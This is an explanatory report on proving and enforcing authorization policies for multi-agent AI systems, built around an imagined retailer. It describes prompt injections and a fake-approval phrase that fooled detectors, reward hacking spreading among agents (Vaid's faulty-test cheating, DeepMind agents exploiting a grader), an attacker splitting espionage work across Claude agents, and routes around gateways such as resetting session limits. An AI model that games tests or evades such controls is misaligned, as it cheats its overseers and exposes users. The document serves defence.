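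*Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) presents PCAS, a system that records how information moves in a graph of tool calls, their results and messages. Links in the graph show which events contributed to which. In the example with two agents, a path would lead from the customer record through the summary to the email. A rule could block any email at the end of such a path, even when the path passes through several agents. A monitor outside the agents enforces the rules.

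The graph can still include dependencies that don't exist. A language model reads everything in its context at once, so the software may have to assume that each new message depends on all of it. An email about a parcel would then count as derived from every record the agent had read, even if it contained nothing from them.

PCAS enforces rules deterministically, which is a weaker guarantee than a proof about all possible requests. Its rule language, like Rego, is derived from Datalog, so engineers who compared an old version of the rules with a new one might not get an answer.

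Most research systems in this area come with measurements instead of such proofs. Ray reviews several of them and finds that each chooses a policy language and a way to check it, then reports how often violations occur in experiments. AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, provides a language for writing runtime rules. Kamath and colleagues combine an SMT solver with limits on what the model can generate, so that the agent follows rules about the order of its actions.

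Another of these systems, by Wang and colleagues (2025), uses probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely a system is to reach a bad state. It bases the calculation on a model of the agent's behaviour and bounds the error. This could warn the retailer that an agent is likely to make a forbidden call several steps before it does. But the result is a probability that depends on how well the model fits the agent, while a proof about permissions holds however the agent behaves.

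### When a detector has to judge the content

Some rules depend on what a text means. The retailer could forbid only emails that contain personal data, which would let its agents write to couriers freely. But no formula over the fields of a tool call can determine whether text contains personal data. The retailer would need a detector, usually another language model, and the detector will make mistakes.

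Ray gives a formula for how these mistakes add up. Suppose each call has a probability q of being a violation, the detector misses a violation with probability m, and the calls are independent. The probability that at least one violation gets through in H calls is:

```
1 - (1 - q*m)^H
```

If one in a thousand of a support agent's calls is a violation and the detector misses 5% of violations, an agent that makes 200 calls a day has about a 1% chance of getting one through each day. If all 3,000 agents had the same rates, about 30 violations would get through every day.

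A company can set the detector's threshold so that the risk stays below a chosen limit. Ray uses conformal risk control, a statistical method that chooses the threshold from known examples of violations. Its guarantee holds on average, provided that future violations resemble the examples. To keep the daily risk for one agent below 1%, the simplest version of the method divides 1% by 200 calls, so the detector may miss only one violation in 20,000. The retailer would need about 20,000 examples of violations to show that the detector meets this limit, even if it caught them all. Ray also has a version that avoids the division by using whole sessions as examples, but the company then needs recordings of many sessions that went wrong.

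Ray's experiments show that such guarantees can require blocking many legitimate instructions. Twenty-three language models judged 132 short instructions from the AgentDojo security benchmark, of which 35 were goals that an attacker might inject. When Ray set the limit on missed violations at 5%, the method made every model block everything. This was due more to the small sample than to the models, because half of the 35 examples is too few to certify a 5% limit even for a perfect detector. With a limit of 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the legitimate instructions.

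An attacker can make the detector miss more violations. When Ray added a short phrase claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, the share of missed violations rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 models in this test. Ray proves that a session's risk is at most the original limit plus the number of calls times the largest increase an attacker can cause. With 200 calls and an increase of 20 points, this bound is far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

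Ray also ran a small agent on 949 tasks with and without a detector. One detector reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it stopped 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of completed tasks fell from 25% to 18%. A more lenient detector stopped 12% of the calls and let 30 attacks succeed, which was not a statistically significant reduction from 45.

In a matched comparison on 389 tasks, 22 attacks succeeded only when the lenient detector was present. Ray attributes such cases to the agent's reaction, since an agent that is refused may try something else. Ordinary variation between runs may explain some of them. Either way, a company cannot predict a detector's effect just by scoring it on recordings of agents that were never refused.

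The retailer can still use a detector without weakening its proofs if the detector's verdict appears only in forbid rules, which can only refuse calls. A mistaken verdict can then block a legitimate email or fail to stop a bad one, but it cannot give an agent access to the payroll file when the other rules deny it.

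## Does the method still work when agents delegate and combine their permissions?

Adding agents hardly affects the solver. Their ability to pass data, requests and rights to one another matters much more, because a proof about what each agent can do alone may not cover what several can do together.

### One query for 3,000 agents

The solver treats the principal as an unknown, so a single proof that no support agent can read payroll covers every support agent, whether there are 10 or 10 million. The running time depends on how many rules there are and how complicated their conditions are.

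This advantage shrinks if agents have their own exceptions. Suppose managers give each of the 3,000 agents a personal refund limit, each written as a separate rule. The solver might still handle these rules, since each names only one agent, but Torlak's speed tests covered far smaller sets. The officer has a harder problem, because the invariant "no agent can refund more than $200" now needs a list of exempt agents, and someone has to keep that list correct. Such exceptions may become more common, because AWS has just previewed separate identities for individual agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026).

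The retailer could instead store each agent's limit as data:

```
permit (principal in Team::"support", action == Action::"issueRefund", resource)
when { context.amount <= principal.refundLimit };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"issueRefund", resource)
when { context.amount > 50000 };
```

The permit rule replaces 3,000 separate ones. The officer can't prove anything about refund amounts from that rule alone, because the solver can choose any value for an agent's limit. The forbid rule caps each refund at $500, so the officer can prove that no agent exceeds that amount, whatever limits the managers enter.

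### Groups of agents

If agents can pass everything to one another, the officer only needs to check the group containing all 12 of the retailer's kinds of agent. A group can then do whatever any of its members can do, and adding a member never reduces that, so a proof that the full group can't do something also covers every smaller group. Checking each group separately would mean checking 2^12 − 1 = 4,095 combinations of kinds, or a number with 904 digits if individual agents were counted instead.

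For example, to leak a customer record, one agent must read it and one must email an outsider. The officer can give the solver two unknown principals, which may or may not be the same agent:

```
allowed(p1, readCustomer, record)
and allowed(p2, sendEmail, message)
and the message goes outside the company
```

If no values make this true, no group of any size can leak a record this way. Checking for a harm that takes three steps requires three unknown principals, even if the retailer has a million agents.

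Totals, however, grow with the number of agents, and a query about a single agent would not reveal them. If 1,000 support agents may each refund $5,000 a day, together they can refund $5 million a day without breaking a rule.

The worst-case bound is safe because agents that don't share everything can't do more than agents that do. But it also raises false alarms. The retailer's support agents read customer records and its purchasing agents email suppliers, so the solver would return a counterexample even if the two groups never communicate. Almost any useful fleet has some agents that read confidential data and others that write to outsiders. The take-grant model has the same weakness when a single supervisor connects the whole fleet. The bound is most useful for rights that no agent should have, such as changing the bank account into which the company receives payments.

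Combinations of ordinary rights still need attention because people have already used them to do harm. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group, GTG-1002, that used Anthropic's Claude for cyber espionage. The group had Claude split the work into harmless-looking parts and had other Claude agents carry them out.

### Limits on communication

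The retailer can reduce the false alarms by specifying which kinds of agent may message which others. A program can then mark every kind that reads customer records, follow the links from those kinds, and mark every kind it reaches. It raises an alarm only if a marked kind can email outsiders. Twelve kinds have at most 132 one-way links between them, so the check takes at most 132 steps and doesn't require listing the 4,095 groups.

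Suppose support agents can message scheduling agents, and purchasing agents can message support agents about late deliveries. No path leads from support to purchasing, so the false alarm disappears. If someone later lets scheduling agents message purchasing agents, the alarm returns, although nobody has changed a rule about customer records or email.

The analysis has to include every channel that can carry data between agents, including shared folders, ticket systems and common memory as well as messages. The gateway also has to control all of these channels. If one agent can write to a folder that another agent reads, it can pass data to that agent even if the list of permitted messages includes none between them.

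The retailer could also limit what a message contains. Support agents might send purchasing agents only a product number and a quantity, which is enough to request more stock. This would stop an agent from accidentally forwarding a customer's record. It would be less effective against agents that deliberately cooperate, since they could split a 16-digit payment card number across four quantities of up to 9,999.

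### Do agents misbehave together?

Recent experiments show that misconduct can spread from one agent to another, which is a reason to plan for every agent misbehaving at once. If agents instead misbehaved independently, each on 1% of days, two particular agents would misbehave on the same day only once in 10,000 days.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agent could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. The instructions forbade cheating.

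When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave agents a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented this. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats in the file cheated too.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share in that later round was 12% instead of 30%.

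Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a similar case at Google DeepMind, where 100 agents were working on 71 open problems. They had correctly solved 37 in just under an hour when one agent, on its own, found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

These studies don't show that agents will pool their permissions to get around a policy. The agents copied a trick that each could already carry out alone, and in Vaid's experiments only an instruction forbade it. About 80% of Vaid's agents ran on one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the networks, no agent cheated after moving on to a second problem.

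Still, the results are good evidence against treating agents' failures as independent. Suppose a support agent discovers that it can pay a $600 refund as three refunds of $200 and records this in notes that other support agents read. Hundreds of them might be doing the same within an hour. The retailer should therefore set limits that it could afford even if every agent of one kind reached them.

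### Rights that only shrink

Agents also delegate tasks to each other, along with the authority to carry them out. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) argues that keeping permissions correct as agents delegate is a separate problem from prompt injection and would remain even if nobody could trick an agent.

In Tallam's main example, an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could change a company's valuation. An orchestrating agent divides the work, a retrieval agent collects documents, and a third agent writes the summary. The retrieval agent can search the files on the deal but not a restricted workspace, which contains a memo about a possible liability. Even if every access decision is correct, the analyst may receive a summary that looks complete but leaves out the memo.

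An agent that inherits everything its user may do has far more access than its task needs, but one that has only its own permissions may not be able to finish. The usual compromise is to let each agent pass on some of its rights but never add to them:

```
rights passed to agent 3 ⊆ rights passed to agent 2 ⊆ rights passed to agent 1
```

An invariant that holds for the first grant then holds for every grant in the chain. The gateway can check each step by using the solver to look for a request that satisfies "passed on and not held", just as the officer compares two versions of a policy. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a similar rule. In that system, once several independent evaluators approve an action, the agent receives a temporary identity whose powers cannot exceed the limits in the approval.

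Tallam also reviews several protocols for delegation. One, by Prakash, uses tokens that let an agent add restrictions but not remove them. A check takes 0.049 milliseconds, and the test versions rejected all 600 attempted attacks. For longer chains of delegation, the restrictions are written in a language based on Datalog. Datalog policies are difficult to compare, but this matters less here because adding a restriction to a token can never make it allow more.

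### Using an agent's rights for someone else

Suppose a prompt injection makes support agent 417 ask the payroll agent what a store manager earned last month. The payroll agent reads the payroll file, as its permissions allow, and replies. Agent 417 now has the manager's pay, but the invariant "no support agent can read payroll" still holds because agent 417 never opened the file. This is the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate rights uses them for someone who lacks them.

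The gateway could refuse the call unless both the payroll agent and the original requester are allowed to read the file. This requires the call to identify the original requester. One of AWS's example systems issues a token that combines the user's identity with the agent's.

But applying this rule everywhere would stop ordinary work. Customers can't issue their own refunds, and the retailer has support agents partly to do it for them. The officer therefore has to decide which requests each agent may carry out on its own authority. For example, the payroll agent might tell other agents how many hours someone worked but not what they earned.

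PAuth, another of the protocols in Tallam's review, derives the expected tool calls from the task description. In its tests, it completed every harmless task and gave a warning for every injected attack. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) also starts from the point that a delegated right doesn't make every request that uses it legitimate. It proposes a cryptographic proof tied to one agent, one request, its context and one version of the policy, so that nobody can reuse the proof for something else. The paper's model covers only one agent and one gateway, and it lists longer chains as a limitation.

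### Withdrawing a right

If the gateway checks the current policy on every call, a right that the retailer withdraws is gone by the next call. A token that carries its own rights keeps working until it expires, so an agent that makes 10 calls a second with a 15-minute token could make up to 9,000 calls after the retailer withdraws the right.

Parakhin, whose work Tallam reviews, suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a token before a fresh check. If the limit is 20, the agent can make at most 20 unauthorized calls, however fast it works. In Parakhin's analysis, this method reduced unauthorized operations by a factor of 120.

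Chen's AITH protocol sends out withdrawals of permission within one second, and a program has checked the proofs of its five security theorems. In the reported results, 79.5% of actions went ahead automatically, 14.4% did not go ahead, and 6.1% were sent to a person. If the retailer's 600,000 daily calls divided the same way, people would have to decide 36,600 of them a day. At 10 seconds each, that would take about 13 full-time reviewers.

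Withdrawing a right doesn't erase what agents have already learned. If an agent loses access to a file halfway through a task, its earlier summary of the file may still reach the user. Tallam describes three times at which a system could check permissions:

- **At the start:** this is simple but misses later changes.
- **At each access:** this catches changes, but a task may fail when it is half done.
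- **Before delivery:** this stops unauthorized results from reaching the user, but the agents may have done the work for nothing.

A system can also get permissions wrong without any attack. On a commercial AI platform that Tallam studied, a user's session sometimes failed to connect to the right workspace, and the software continued with access to the whole system instead of only that workspace. In a related fault, the software reported that a user had entered a workspace when the restrictions had not taken effect. Engineers fixed both faults by making the request fail in these cases. A solver would not have found either fault, because it takes the identity and scope of a request as given. Tallam's evidence comes from only one platform, but similar faults could plausibly occur on others.

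### What combined data reveals

Suppose one of the retailer's agents can read the shift plan and another can read the total wage cost of each shift. Monday's shift cost $1,240 and Tuesday's cost $1,060. The same people worked the same hours on both days, except for one worker who was absent on Tuesday. If the agents combine this information, they can work out that the absent worker earned $180 on Monday, although neither agent has opened the payroll file.

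The officer could forbid this combination with an invariant that agents able to communicate may not, between them, read both sources. The solver can check that invariant but can't generate it, because the policy doesn't describe what someone could calculate from the data. Tallam considers the general problem unsolved. The agents may find new sources as they work, and a language model combines the information in ways nobody has formally specified.

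Attackers can exploit the same gap. Tallam cites an attack that splits a legitimate request into parts that are each harmless but together break the security policy. It succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. PCAS can block known combinations because it records which results contributed to which. According to Tallam, it raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%. None of the protocols in the review meets all seven of Tallam's requirements, and it is unclear whether combining the protocols would create new faults.

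### Where AgentCore and Greenlight stop

AgentCore can track actions across a chain of agents to some extent. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* explains that an application attaches a session identifier to its first request. A signed token carries the identifier and the original caller's identity from one agent to the next. If a support agent reads a customer record and calls a second agent to send an email, both actions can appear in one history. A temporal policy in Dogwood can then block the email even though a different agent read the record. But if the first agent leaves a summary in a shared folder and the second finds it in another session, the policy does not block the leak.

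Because the caller supplies the session identifier, it can also start a new session with an empty history. AWS warns that a limit on the number of calls therefore applies to each session separately. An agent that chooses its own identifiers could refund $5,000, start a new session and refund another $5,000. The retailer should let trusted software choose the identifier instead. Adding or editing a temporal policy also resets the count, because it ends the open sessions.

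The retailer also can't easily set one limit for all its support agents. On a gateway that authenticates callers, two callers who use the same identifier still have separate histories. They could also share an identity, but then the gateway could no longer tell them apart. AWS also allows only one authorization request at a time in each session, so if all 600,000 calls came within eight hours, the gateway would have to decide one every 48 milliseconds. It would be simpler for the refund service to keep the overall total and refuse further refunds once the total reaches the limit.

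The history also doesn't follow a chain into another AWS account or region. Many companies use separate accounts to isolate sensitive systems. If the retailer did this for payroll, a chain of agents that crossed into the payroll account would lose its history there. The same would happen when a purchasing agent called a supplier's agent in the supplier's account.

In February 2026, AWS's Byron Cook described automated reasoning as a way to prove or disprove safety properties of systems with several agents (*A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust*, All Things Distributed). Greenlight doesn't yet cover such systems, but support for them is among its planned features, according to CBINEWS. For now, the retailer's engineers would themselves have to write the queries with two unknown principals and keep a list of which agents can communicate.

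## Can people state the right rules and understand the answers?

Every check described so far starts with a person turning a business rule into a formula. Few companies keep their rules in a form that makes this easy. In CBINEWS's report on Greenlight, Dickson says most company policies are in folders, in the heads of a few long-serving employees, or in exceptions that nobody wrote down. Another analyst, Shashi Bellamkonda, adds that the security, legal, communications and finance departments have to agree on a rule before anyone can formalize it. Finance can set a refund limit, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers.

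Pogorelec says LoanLogics wants its agents to follow thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. Few companies could pay experts to translate that many by hand, so several products now let a language model write the first draft.

### Drafting with a model and an analyser

In AgentCore, a language model drafts Cedar rules from an administrator's description, and Cedar validates them against the schema. AWS says that Cedar Analysis then looks for rules that allow or deny everything, and that errors from either check are used to correct the rules.

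Suppose the retailer's staff handbook contains this sentence: "With a photo of the damage, a support agent may refund $50 to $200 on an order." The model might produce these three conditions in turn, with amounts in cents:

```
draft 1:  context.photo && context.amount >= 5000 && context.amount <= 200
draft 2:  context.hasPhoto && context.amount >= 5000 && context.amount <= 200
draft 3:  context.hasPhoto && context.amount >= 5000 && context.amount <= 20000
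```

Draft 1 fails validation because the field's name in the schema is `hasPhoto`. In draft 2, the model converted $50 into cents but not $200. No amount is both at least 5,000 and at most 200, so the analysis reports that the rule can never apply. Draft 3 passes every check. It is well formed, it applies to some requests but not all, and no forbid rule cancels it.

But the handbook's author meant to limit total refunds to $200 per order, while draft 3 applies that limit to each refund. A support agent could refund $200 on the same order five times. The analysis can't detect this because neither the schema nor the draft includes refund totals.

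AWS reports that the feedback significantly improves the drafts' accuracy, but gives no figure. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a similar loop in which a second language model also compares the draft's meaning with the original text. This comparison could catch draft 3, or miss it if the second model reads "$200 on an order" the same way the first one did.

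Mondl and colleagues tried their loop on a policy of 88 rules for agents that work with medical records. Other researchers had translated only 23 of the 88 by hand. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs of the agents through the generated policy. On ordinary tasks with no attacker, the policy blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent tried to write something.

It is hard to tell from the block rate alone whether that is a good result. Two of the rules that blocked the most calls require an agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before it writes anything. If the recorded agents never did either, the policy was right to block them, and the 88 rules don't suit those agents. But if the drafts are stricter than the text, the loop made mistakes. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers turn the protection off altogether when policies are too narrow.

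### How accurate are the translations?

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), which is about instructions to control systems, defines a translator's accuracy as the probability that its output is equivalent to the formula the user intended. This is also the right definition for the retailer's officer, but accuracy in this sense is hard to measure because the user usually hasn't written down the intended formula.

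The best measurements for access policies compare the policy with the source sentence, as a substitute for what the writer intended. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) translated 714 sentences from four public datasets. In their system, a model fills in a fixed template for each sentence (who may, must or must not do what, to which resource, under which condition), and an ordinary program builds the policy from the template. The researchers graded the outputs of several systems themselves, in shuffled order and with the systems' names hidden. Their own system was faithful to the sentence in 95.7% of cases (31 errors), compared with 83.9% to 90.3% for the other systems.

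Results depend heavily on the test material and the scoring. Habib and colleagues mention an earlier system, by Lawal and colleagues, that scored 99% on policy text written by a language model. On the four datasets, which have the tangled sentences of real documents, that system's output exactly matched the reference answer for only 3.7% to 18.7% of sentences. Habib and colleagues' own system scored between 30% and 64% on exact matching. This measure is too harsh, though, because there is often more than one correct way to write a rule.

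They also measured how many errors checks of form can miss. An earlier system of theirs ran five tests on each finished policy, including one for rules that both allow and deny the same access. When they deliberately made rules in correct policies too broad, the tests caught only 9.2% of these errors. For example, a sentence might let someone see a patient's medical identifier, while the rule let them see the whole record. Cedar Analysis is more powerful than those five tests, so the figure doesn't apply to it directly, but an overly broad rule like this would pass its standard checks for the same reason draft 3 does.

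Back-translation is a better filter. Habib and colleagues' system translates each rule back into English and asks a model whether the source sentence states that rule. Together with a few simpler checks, this flagged 10.5% of the sentences, or about 75, for a person to review, including 26 of the 31 errors. If the retailer's handbook had 400 such sentences and the same rates applied, about 17 translations would be wrong. The officer would review 42 sentences and, even after judging all of them correctly, would miss about three errors in the sentences that weren't flagged.

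The retailer might do worse than this because so many of its rules contain limits. The template records only the name of a condition, such as "after registration closes", and the policy language that Habib and colleagues export to can't express conditions, so the export keeps them as comments. Their score is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would get a $200 limit or a 90-day window right in a policy that a gateway can enforce.

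AWS has not published an accuracy figure for Dogwood, whose rules about past actions can go wrong in more ways. Dogwood's drafting tool splits a document into single rules and sets aside those that Dogwood can't express, such as a ban on transfers at weekends. A model translates the rest, and the tool returns any compiler errors to it for a limited number of rounds. Setting the inexpressible rules aside early is sensible because, as AWS explains, a model that tried to translate them could produce a valid policy that enforces the wrong thing.

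AWS also lists the ambiguities that cause trouble. At the retailer, they could look like this:

| Handbook wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| "At most three refunds an hour" | Three by each agent, or three for each customer? |
| "No discount after a refund" | After the agent attempts a refund, or only after one succeeds? |
| "If the customer has recently verified their identity" | Within what period? |
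| "Refunds over $200 need approval" | Does the refund tool count dollars or cents? |

One word in the formal version can matter just as much. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes a rule that forbids a transfer within a minute of the last one. Writing "request" instead of "response" is also valid, but the rule then forbids every transfer forever, for the same reason as in the bank's approval rule.

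Even AWS's descriptions of what counts as a request seem to differ. According to its guide to the drafting tool, a refund the gateway denied still counts towards a limit on requests. But *Authoring temporal policies* defines a request event as one the gateway records "for each authorized request", and lists denied calls under errors. If the limit is three refunds an hour, an agent with one denied attempt would have two left according to the guide, but possibly three according to the definition. An officer would have to test the gateway to find out which applies.

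### Platzer's objection

André Platzer, a computer scientist who works on proofs about physical control systems, told IEEE Spectrum in December 2026 that one can never be sure English was formalized correctly. A better translator would not resolve this objection, because a proof connects one formula to another, and what the handbook's author meant is not a formula. Dickson similarly says in CBINEWS that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right.

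Platzer's objection also limits what vendors can promise. An AWS director says in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) that Greenlight provides "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement". If the retailer approved draft 3, its gateway would enforce that draft 100% of the time and still allow repeated refunds. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification becomes the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, but Platzer's objection leads to the same conclusion.

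Several methods replace the question "is this formula right?" with smaller questions that the handbook's author can answer, though no known method makes it certain that the formula is right.

The officer could ask the solver for two refunds on the same order that draft 3 allows and that add up to more than $200. The solver would return a counterexample, such as two refunds of $150 each, and the author would see at once that this is wrong. But the officer has to think of totals before asking, because a query about a single refund would never reveal the problem.

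Greenlight replays recorded calls to show which ones a rule change would block. This is a good way to find rules that are too strict, because the log contains many legitimate calls. It is much less useful for finding rules that are too permissive, because the log may not include the calls they wrongly allow. For example, the replay would show no problem with draft 3 if no agent had yet refunded the same order five times.

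*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a more demanding kind of replay. For each recorded call, a language model reads the English policy and the preceding conversation, then decides whether the call should go ahead. The formal policy has to give the same verdict unless someone establishes that the model was wrong. The paper acknowledges that this measures agreement with the model's interpretation of the policy. It also uses back-translation by a model that never sees the original sentence, so the model cannot just repeat it.

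**Comparison with the previous policy.** Unlike replay, this comparison finds any access that an edit adds. It misses mistakes that both versions share, and a company's first policy has no earlier version to compare with. For a first policy, the retailer could have two people, or two different models, translate the handbook separately. The solver could then look for requests that one translation allows and the other denies, and the retailer could ask the handbook's author about each one. This would still miss any misreading common to both translations.

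With these methods, Platzer's objection is much less serious for short, blunt invariants than for detailed rules. The retailer might let a model draft 400 refund and discount rules but have its own staff write 30 invariants, such as "no support agent can read payroll". A mistranslated rule could then do serious harm only in ways that the invariants don't cover. But even a short invariant can be ambiguous. "Read payroll" might mean opening the payroll file or learning what is in it, and a support agent can learn what a manager earns without opening the file if the payroll agent tells it.

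### Reading the answer

For the retailer's edit that allowed small goodwill refunds on older orders, the output of AWS's comparison tool could look like this:

| Principal type | Action | Resource type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | issueRefund | Order | More permissive |
| Agent | readPayroll | File | Equivalent |

To judge the first row, the officer also needs an example, such as the $40 refund on a 400-day-old order. Judging that example requires knowledge of the business but not of logic, and the same is true of judging Access Analyzer's findings.

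It is less clear how well people can read the policies. AWS claims that auditors without a technical background can understand a Cedar rule about bulk discounts, and Mondl and colleagues also call Cedar easy for non-experts to read and write. Neither reports how often readers interpret a rule correctly.

AWS also writes that logical errors in policies are not easy for people to detect. Both claims may be true, because a person can understand each rule separately and still miss how two of them interact. One of the rules AWS published for its imaginary private bank had its "unless" condition reversed, even though the people who wrote it presumably knew the language well.

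Some of the difficulty is that people can read the same English rule differently. In Habib and colleagues' study, two people independently classified each rule as a permission, a prohibition, a duty or a grouping of users or resources. Their agreement was 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is high, but these were careful readers who only had to name the type of rule. People who also have to work out a rule's exact limits will probably disagree more often.

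### Counting what an edit allows

A list of findings is easier to handle if the most important come first. Eiers and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring how permissive a policy is by counting the requests it allows.

For the retailer's refund rules, the count is simple enough to do by hand. Take one agent and one order, amounts from one cent upwards, and order ages from 0 to 3,650 days:

| Policy | Requests it allows | Change |
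|---|---|---|
| Original: up to $200, up to 90 days | 20,000 × 91 = 1,820,000 | |
| Faulty edit: also up to $50 at any age | 1,820,000 + 5,000 × 3,560 = 19,620,000 | almost 11 times as many |
| Correct edit: also up to $50, up to 120 days | 1,820,000 + 5,000 × 30 = 1,970,000 | 8% more |

Both edits get the status "more permissive", but only the count for the faulty one would surprise an officer who expected a small concession.

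The counts depend on the limits chosen for the data. If the officer had set the limit at 365 days, the faulty edit would have less than doubled the total. File names with wildcards have infinitely many matches, so a count has to stop at some maximum length.

A count is also a poor measure of harm. An edit that lets support agents read the payroll file adds one request per agent, so it would come last in a ranking by size. The retailer could sort findings first by the sensitivity of the resource and then by count. Someone would have to decide which resources are sensitive, but that list is short and changes slowly.

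### Does approval fatigue return?

Bellamkonda says in CBINEWS that people who approve every action start to miss things. The same could happen to people who approve policy changes, particularly when software proposes them. After deployment, a team can give Greenlight records of recent agent activity, and the service proposes new rules for the team to approve. Millward reports that Greenlight can also propose updates as agents gain access to new tools and data. AWS expects the service to need less human intervention over time.

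The number of decisions could be manageable. If Greenlight proposed one change a day for each of the retailer's 12 kinds of agent, and the officer spent 10 minutes on each change, the reviews would take two hours a day, a tiny fraction of the time needed to approve every tool call.

Monotony is harder to avoid. If 49 of every 50 proposals are fine, the officer will see a bad one about every four days and approve dozens in between. Filtering reduces the workload and also raises the share of bad proposals among those the officer reads. In Habib and colleagues' study, one in 23 translations overall was wrong, compared with about one in three of those the check flagged, which gives a reviewer much more reason to keep reading closely.

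The solver can do some of this filtering for the retailer. A change to plain Cedar rules that only removes access can't expose payroll to anyone new, and if it blocks legitimate work, somebody will complain. The retailer could apply such changes without review and save the officer's attention for those that add access. It could also automatically approve changes that add access but stay within a maximum policy, as OpenShell's developers have proposed.

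Rules proposed from activity logs may allow things agents shouldn't do, because the logs record whatever agents did or tried to do. Suppose a prompt injection makes support agents try to export the customer list 300 times in a week, and the gateway refuses each time. Software that treats refusals as unmet needs could propose a rule allowing the export, with the 300 attempts as justification, and a tired reviewer might find that persuasive. Replaying the recorded calls against the new rule would not help much, since a rule drafted from those calls will fit them.

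Small changes can also add up, as they can with OpenShell's budgets. If twenty proposals in a row each raise a refund limit by 5%, a $200 limit becomes about $530, so the officer should also compare each proposal with the policy from the last full review.

The retailer could check whether its reviewers are still paying attention with the method Habib and colleagues used on their structural tests. Each month, someone could add 20 rules that are deliberately too broad to the queue of proposals, with a safeguard that stops them from taking effect. If the reviewers approved eight of the 20, a similar share of real mistakes might be getting through. The retailer could then cut the number of proposals or have a second person read the ones that add access.

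## What harm can agents do inside a verified policy?

Even if the retailer's officer has worded every invariant correctly and the solver has proved them all, the proofs establish only which requests the gateway will allow. Agents can still do harm through requests the policy permits, connections that bypass the gateway, or data they are allowed to pass on. The real system may also differ from the one the solver checked, and a tool may have effects missing from its description.

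### Where the harm gets in

**The policy permits the harmful action.** A scheduling agent writes a shift plan that leaves a warehouse without a trained first-aider on Saturday night. The gateway allows the write because it checks only whether this agent may write to this plan. The retailer could add a rule against this particular harm by having ordinary code count the first-aiders and include the number in the request, but nobody can list everything that makes a shift plan bad.

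Permissions still limit the damage from harms that no rule describes, but the limits add up across agents, as they do for refunds. If the retailer has 250 purchasing agents that may each place 200 orders a day, worth up to $2,000 apiece, the policy allows $100 million of orders a day. A daily cap of $10,000 per agent would reduce this to $2.5 million.

**The traffic doesn't pass through the gateway.** The warehouse's electric doors accept commands from any computer on the local network, including the machines that run the scheduling agents. The officer has proved that the gateway refuses every request to open a door, but an agent that can run its own programs could bypass the gateway and send the command straight to the door. The retailer can prevent this by blocking every connection from those machines except the one to the gateway. A solver can check the rules that make up this block, much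 as Microsoft's cloud business uses Z3 to check its network settings.

**The real set-up differs from the one the solver examined.** An engineer sets the gateway to log refusals without enforcing them, then forgets to switch it back. Every proof about the policy is still correct, but the gateway no longer enforces it. Or a nightly backup copies the payroll file into a folder that support agents may read. The solver has proved that these agents can't open the original file, but nothing in the policy refers to the copy.

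Running the proof again wouldn't reveal either mistake, because the policy hasn't changed. The retailer has to test the running system. A program could use a support agent's identity to request the payroll file every hour and raise an alarm if the gateway allows the request. Staff could find stray copies by adding an invented employee to the payroll file and searching the other folders for that name.

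**A tool does more than its description says.** Support agents are allowed to use a tool that changes a customer's email address. Its description lists the inputs, a customer number and a new address, but doesn't mention that the retailer's website sends password resets to the address on file. A stranger who persuades an agent to change the address can then take over the account, even though the officer has proved that no support agent can reset a password. AgentCore generates its schema from such descriptions, so the solver can't account for an effect they omit. Greenlight has a similar gap because it assumes that tools correctly report what they did. To find such effects, someone has to read the tool's code, or call the tool and look for everything that changes.

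**An agent can cause harm by writing false data into a field it is allowed to change.** A purchasing agent may read invoices and update suppliers' records. A forged invoice gives a new bank account number for a real supplier, and the agent copies the number into the supplier's record. At month's end the finance department's payment program, which isn't an agent and doesn't use the gateway, sends $80,000 to the thief. The number was a valid value for the field, and no formula about the request can distinguish the supplier's account from the thief's. The retailer could hold every such change until someone has phoned the supplier on a number it already had.

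### Anthropic's tests: open access by mistake

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, both reported that AI agents had taken harmful actions on the real internet during cybersecurity tests. Each test asked an agent to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network, and the models ran without some of their usual safeguards. The agents had internet access in both cases, but for different reasons.

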